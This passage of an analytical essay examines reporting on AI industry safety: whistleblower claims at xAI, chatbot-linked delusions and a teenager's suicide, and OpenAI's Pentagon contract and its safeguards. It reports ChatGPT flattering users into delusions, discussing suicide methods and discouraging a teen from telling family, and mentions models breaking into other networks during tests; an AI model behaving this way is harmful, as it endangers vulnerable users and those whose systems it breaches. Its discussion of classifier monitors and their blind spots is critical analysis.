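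Kim's account supports what Field's sources said about how little weight safety had at xAI, but contradicts what the second source said about Musk. Bellan (2026) reported in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* that Kim's lawyers blame Ba, his supervisor, and say Musk ordered proper safety testing. They allege that Ba told Kim "AI will kill us all anyway". They also say that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that EU law required, until Musk intervened. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, described Ba as the leader of research and safety at xAI, so if Kim is right, the executive responsible for safety was resisting it.

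Both versions could be partly true. A chief executive can insist on tests for weapons knowledge and still want a chatbot that swears and makes sexual jokes. Kim's lawyers also have a tactical reason to spare Musk, since their client looks better if he was following Musk's instructions. Field's second source may have known Musk's wishes only from the company-wide group chat on X where, according to her first source, Musk and his staff made many release decisions. The second source's claim about Musk's motive is the weakest part of her article, because no document or other witness in it supports the claim.

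Kim's lawyers took care to write that he believed xAI's conduct was "unlawful". California protects employees who report what they reasonably think is a breach of the law, a limit that signatories of the 2024 letter had complained about. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but legal has a weaker case. A 2025 California law partly addressed this by protecting certain staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it took effect in January 2026, after Kim had lost his job.

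Outsiders have confirmed more about the product than about the company's internal decisions. In July 2025, while Kim still worked there, xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing any safety reports (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The model card took more than a month to appear, according to a later column in The Verge. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok and described "a pattern of disregard for child safety" (*Grok and @grok on X*). In September 2026 a federal judge refused to pause or move a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether xAI was at fault. Anyone could check that the reports were missing, and researchers could repeat the tests, but neither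 can establish whether the cause was Musk, Ba or ordinary haste.

### Chatbots and users' mental health

In 2025, some users wrote to reporters with warnings about AI products, many because a chatbot had told them to. Field discussed these users on 18 September 2025 in *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis*, an episode of The Verge's *Decoder* that she presented. Nearly all the evidence came from the reporting of her guest, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times. "AI psychosis" is an informal name, not a medical diagnosis, for delusions that develop or worsen during long exchanges with a chatbot.

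Hill had begun to receive emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT had helped them make a great discovery. She interviewed some of them, many of whom had no history of mental illness that she knew of. One, Alan Brooks, came to think he was a mathematical genius after about 300 hours of conversation over 21 days. He asked repeatedly whether he was deluded, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it compared him to Leonardo da Vinci.

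The most serious case she covered was that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. His father found months of conversations with ChatGPT on Adam's phone. The chatbot had given Adam crisis hotline numbers, but had also discussed methods with him and at times discouraged him from telling his family.

Hill attributed both kinds of case to the same mechanism. A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so it tends to continue in the direction the user has set. People who rated answers during training preferred agreeable ones, which strengthened this tendency. In a very long conversation, the user's words can outweigh the model's safety training. OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, where users are also most likely to be dependent on the chatbot.

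Field said there seemed to be almost no meaningful safeguards against these spirals, and asked whether OpenAI had oversold the parental controls it announced after Hill's article on Raine. She also mentioned the common criticism that AI companies talk about vague future catastrophes to avoid dealing with harm to vulnerable people now. She had been getting similar emails for months, but told listeners not to draw wider conclusions from them.

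No one from OpenAI took part, so the audience heard its responses second-hand. The company planned to alert parents when a teenager was in crisis and to send sensitive messages to a version of GPT-5 that it considered safer. After the recording, Altman announced plans to estimate users' ages and stop ChatGPT from discussing suicide with teenagers, and Field added this to her introduction. Hill thought OpenAI had not looked hard enough at what its heaviest users were doing, but she did not accuse it of wanting to hurt anyone. When Raine's parents sued, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and argued in November that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

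The transcripts make these cases easier to examine than the claims about xAI, because Hill could read what the chatbot had written. They are less useful for testing than Jones's prompts, because a single prompt cannot reproduce replies that depended on weeks of earlier conversation and on a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The transcripts also cannot show whether a person would have become ill without the chatbot.

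Hill then asked how many people this affected, and she thought the answer was in the companies' own data. OpenAI gave a partial answer in October 2025, estimating that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The company calls such conversations rare, which is true as a percentage. Many of these people would have been in distress without a chatbot, and OpenAI did not estimate how many it had helped or harmed.

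## OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the labs' turn to military work

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned customers from using its models for "weapons development" or for "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the policies and dropped the military ban without announcing it. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the change two days later. The new policy still barred users from harming people or developing weapons, but it no longer ruled out military customers. OpenAI said it had wanted clearer, more universal principles. It later said it hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

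Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had once worked for OpenAI, told The Intercept that the old policy clearly disallowed military work, while the new one emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law". Much military work, including making weapons, is lawful. Two years later, critics of OpenAI's Pentagon contract made much the same objection.

Defence deals soon followed. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to train models on drone data from the weapons maker Anduril to help detect and assess aerial attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) noted that Anthropic had partnered with the defence contractor Palantir a month earlier. In June 2025 OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. By mid-July Anthropic, Google and xAI had Pentagon awards too, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

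OpenAI (2025) described its contract with mostly peaceful examples: health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. The purpose was wider in the contract papers that The Intercept obtained by suing the government and used for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). All four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage" or help commanders make decisions, for uses that included intelligence and "warfighting".

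### Khlaaf's argument about safety

Field interviewed Khlaaf, by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the industry, on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* on 25 September 2025. Introducing the episode, *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, Field listed the deals and said in her own voice that companies which had "seemed to champion safety and ethics" were now selling military technology. She attributed to Khlaaf the stronger view that some leading labs were "far too cavalier" about using generative AI where the risks are high. The episode's title reused Jan Leike's image of safety in the back seat without attributing the judgement to anyone.

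Khlaaf starts with how engineers judge the safety of systems that can kill people. They estimate how likely a system is to hurt someone or damage the environment, and compare that with a limit on acceptable risk. According to a summary of Decoder's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money* (2025), she said in the interview that AI labs had replaced this with other questions, such as whether a model follows human preferences or could help someone build a biological weapon. Answering either question doesn't show how likely a model is to mistake a school for a barracks.

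Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this substitution "safety revisionism". They argue that labs cite an arms race and speculative threats to human existence to justify lower standards for military AI. Their earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (2024), argued that hypothetical dangers were crowding out discussion of how armies already used AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection.

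Khlaaf also had practical objections. Military buyers normally demand very high accuracy and want to trace where every component came from. Commercial models learn from public data that nobody can fully trace and in which an adversary can plant harmful material. She had helped assess the risks of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and told Field that this work was meant to complement the established standards, not replace them.

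Her case is strongest for targeting and weakest for office work, where a person can easily catch a mistake. Her argument became less theoretical in March 2026, when, according to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in Iran. But later that year, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks during tests, which makes it harder to dismiss the labs' warnings about their own systems as speculation. Khlaaf instead took the break-ins as a reason to question whether such companies were fit to help the Pentagon build guardrails.

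### The red lines and the deal

In its talks with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic insisted on two red lines, or uses of its models that it said it would not permit: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, meaning AI systems that kill targets without human oversight. These limits did not rule out all military work. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use its technology on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law, according to a New York Times account quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed autonomous weapons only until the technology became reliable enough.

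The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use", meaning it could use a model for anything the law permits. On Thursday 26 February, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company shared Anthropic's red lines, Axios reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. The next evening, just after the government had moved to blacklist Anthropic, he announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. He said the Pentagon agreed with both principles and "reflects them in law and policy", and that OpenAI had put them into the agreement.

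The Verge published Field's *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* on 2 March. Field reported that the Pentagon had not accepted the limits it had just refused Anthropic, answering the many people who were asking why it would accept them from OpenAI. She attributed this to "sources", but the details came from one anonymous person familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies, who said that OpenAI's deal was much softer than the one Anthropic had sought and that every part of it depended on whether a use was technically legal.

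One of Field's examples shows why a legal limit might not stop mass surveillance. Data brokers sell phone location records in bulk, and the Pentagon can buy them. A model could then work out the normal movements of a great many Americans, whether or not they were suspected of anything. Transformer pointed out that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it bought such records and did not believe it needed a warrant. The purchases therefore predate the contract, but AI makes it practical to analyse the records of a whole population, which would otherwise take too many analysts.

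### OpenAI's case

On 28 February 2026, OpenAI posted *Our agreement with the Department of War*, using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The company argued that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It named a third red line, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, and published extracts from the contract.

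Much of OpenAI's argument concerned how the models would run. They would run in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI would control the "safety stack", its technical protections. These included classifiers, small models that monitor a larger one and can block some of its actions. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work with the military, and OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke it. The company also said the agreement referred to surveillance and weapons laws as they stood, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits.

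Altman thought Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did", according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*. Anthropic held that the law had not caught up with AI, while Altman said OpenAI was "generally quite comfortable with the laws of the US". He said he worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what was legal, but that OpenAI would take on that fight if it had to.

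OpenAI's spokesperson Kate Waters told Field that the Pentagon had not asked for mass surveillance powers. She said the system could not be used on Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, answered that these adjectives did not amount to "a complete prohibition" and left the company's leaders flexibility.

### Contract text and anonymous claims

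Field's central point rests on the contract extracts that OpenAI published, not on her anonymous source. The extracts let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". They also rule out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", but only as consistent with existing legal authorities. Location records on sale to anyone may not count as private, and a programme with almost any limit on it could be called constrained. Axios had reported over the weekend, before Field, that the contract did not explicitly cover publicly available information.

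Jeremy Lewin, an undersecretary in the Trump administration, also supported Field's comparison with Anthropic, saying publicly that OpenAI had accepted a compromise which Anthropic "was offered, and rejected". Another anonymous source, in Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, said the restrictions reflected existing law and policy and that nobody had meant to invent new legal standards. Field's source gave a similar account but added criticism.

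Field's source was more useful on the negotiations, saying that the Pentagon would not give up on collecting and analysing bulk data on Americans. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, largely confirmed this on X when he complained that Anthropic had tried to stop the department from using public databases. His post does not directly contradict Waters, since he was describing the talks with Anthropic and she was speaking for OpenAI.

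The anonymous source also considered the technical safeguards weak, and noted that other labs already used them. The source argued that a classifier cannot detect whether a person reviewed a decision to strike, or whether a request to summarise one American's posts is a single query or part of a surveillance programme. Keeping the models in the cloud would not prevent mass surveillance, the source said, because surveillance on that scale needs so much data that it would run there anyway. Cloud models could also still be used in the steps that lead up to a strike.

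They cannot do the same with the source's claim that the classifiers would not be allowed to block anything the government considered legal. OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack. If it does, it could in principle refuse a lawful request, and its protections would be stronger than the contract extracts suggest. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted by Transformer, said this depended on unpublished contract language.

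### What followed

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quickly used Field's article to argue against the deal. It brought the anonymous source's summary and Shoker's criticism to more readers by quoting them, but it didn't add a second source. It did add public evidence that military agencies buy data, including the NSA's confirmation in 2024 that it bought browsing data. It also quoted Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, conceding that the company could not "protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets".

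On the day Field's article appeared, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to change the contract. OpenAI published the new wording, which forbids intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon understood this to prohibit deliberately tracking them, including with personal information bought commercially. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. Fortune (2026) listed the Defense Intelligence Agency as one of these agencies.

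Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* attributed the change to "widespread backlash" and reported that Altman had approached Michael to rework the terms. Critics had attacked the deal since Friday night, and people had asked Altman thousands of questions on X on Saturday, so Field's article was at most one part of the pressure. Altman told employees that he should not have rushed the announcement, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

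The amendment addressed the location data in Field's example. OpenAI said it was only making its principles clearer, but the addition suggests that the critics had found a gap. The ban covered only intentional surveillance, though, and the published additions did not change the clause on weapons. The Intercept observed that outsiders could not tell whether the promise about intelligence agencies was binding, because OpenAI had not released the whole contract. When a user on X pressed Mulligan, she replied that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language with you".

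OpenAI had asked the government to offer Anthropic the same terms and opposed blacklisting it, but the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that a federal judge in California overturned one designation in August, but that an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, on 25 September.

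That month, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a document, released through the outlet's lawsuit, that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft whose wording it had rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version of the contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final. The Intercept disclosed that it was also suing OpenAI over copyright.

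The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading as the disputed passage, but the government blacked out its text and everything under "System Oversight". Under one legible clause, the engineers whom OpenAI had listed among its safeguards were to help government staff use the system and could be sent to "warfighting support settings", so their job was at least partly to make the technology work for the military. It is still unknown what power they had to stop misuse.

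Khlaaf thought the argument over red lines distracted from the unreliability of generative AI, whose outputs she described as often only 50% accurate. That figure means little without the task it refers to. Her objection still applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not make a model's advice accurate when a person approves each strike.

### "Caved"

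The Verge's headline is much blunter than those on Field's news reports for CNBC. It uses the word "caved", which is a judgement on OpenAI's conduct, and the subheading, "The law doesn't say what Sam Altman claims it does", contradicts Altman by name. The CNBC headlines describe events, such as when OpenAI "dissolves" a team, "reassigns" an executive or "disbands another safety team".

Editors often write headlines, so neither line is reliable evidence of Field's own view. The article itself is better evidence, and it is openly critical: she wrote that OpenAI's reliance on existing law "isn't reassuring" and called its red line on weapons "similarly weak". Her October 2024 article for CNBC had mostly presented facts and left readers to connect them, partly because it was a news report and the later article was an analysis. Even at CNBC, though, she had written that OpenAI "removed" Aleksander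 Madry, a word the company would not have chosen. Stating judgements openly, as the later article does, lets readers recognise and dispute them.

The headline's judgement that OpenAI caved is open to question. Field quoted Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI adviser, who had written on X that employees' "default assumption" should be that the company had caved, but the headline presented this as fact. Caving also means giving up a demand, and Altman's memo of 26 February, written before the deal existed, had already proposed a contract covering any use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", which was close to the Pentagon's standard.

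The subheading is a legal claim, and Field quoted no independent lawyer to support it. She relied on posts by two commentators and on the surveillance programmes that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, which officials had considered legal. Her evidence better supports the narrower charge that Altman presented compliance with existing law as if it were the protection Anthropic had sought. She also printed Waters's denials at length and did not portray Amodei as a hero, noting that he had offered to help the Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable.
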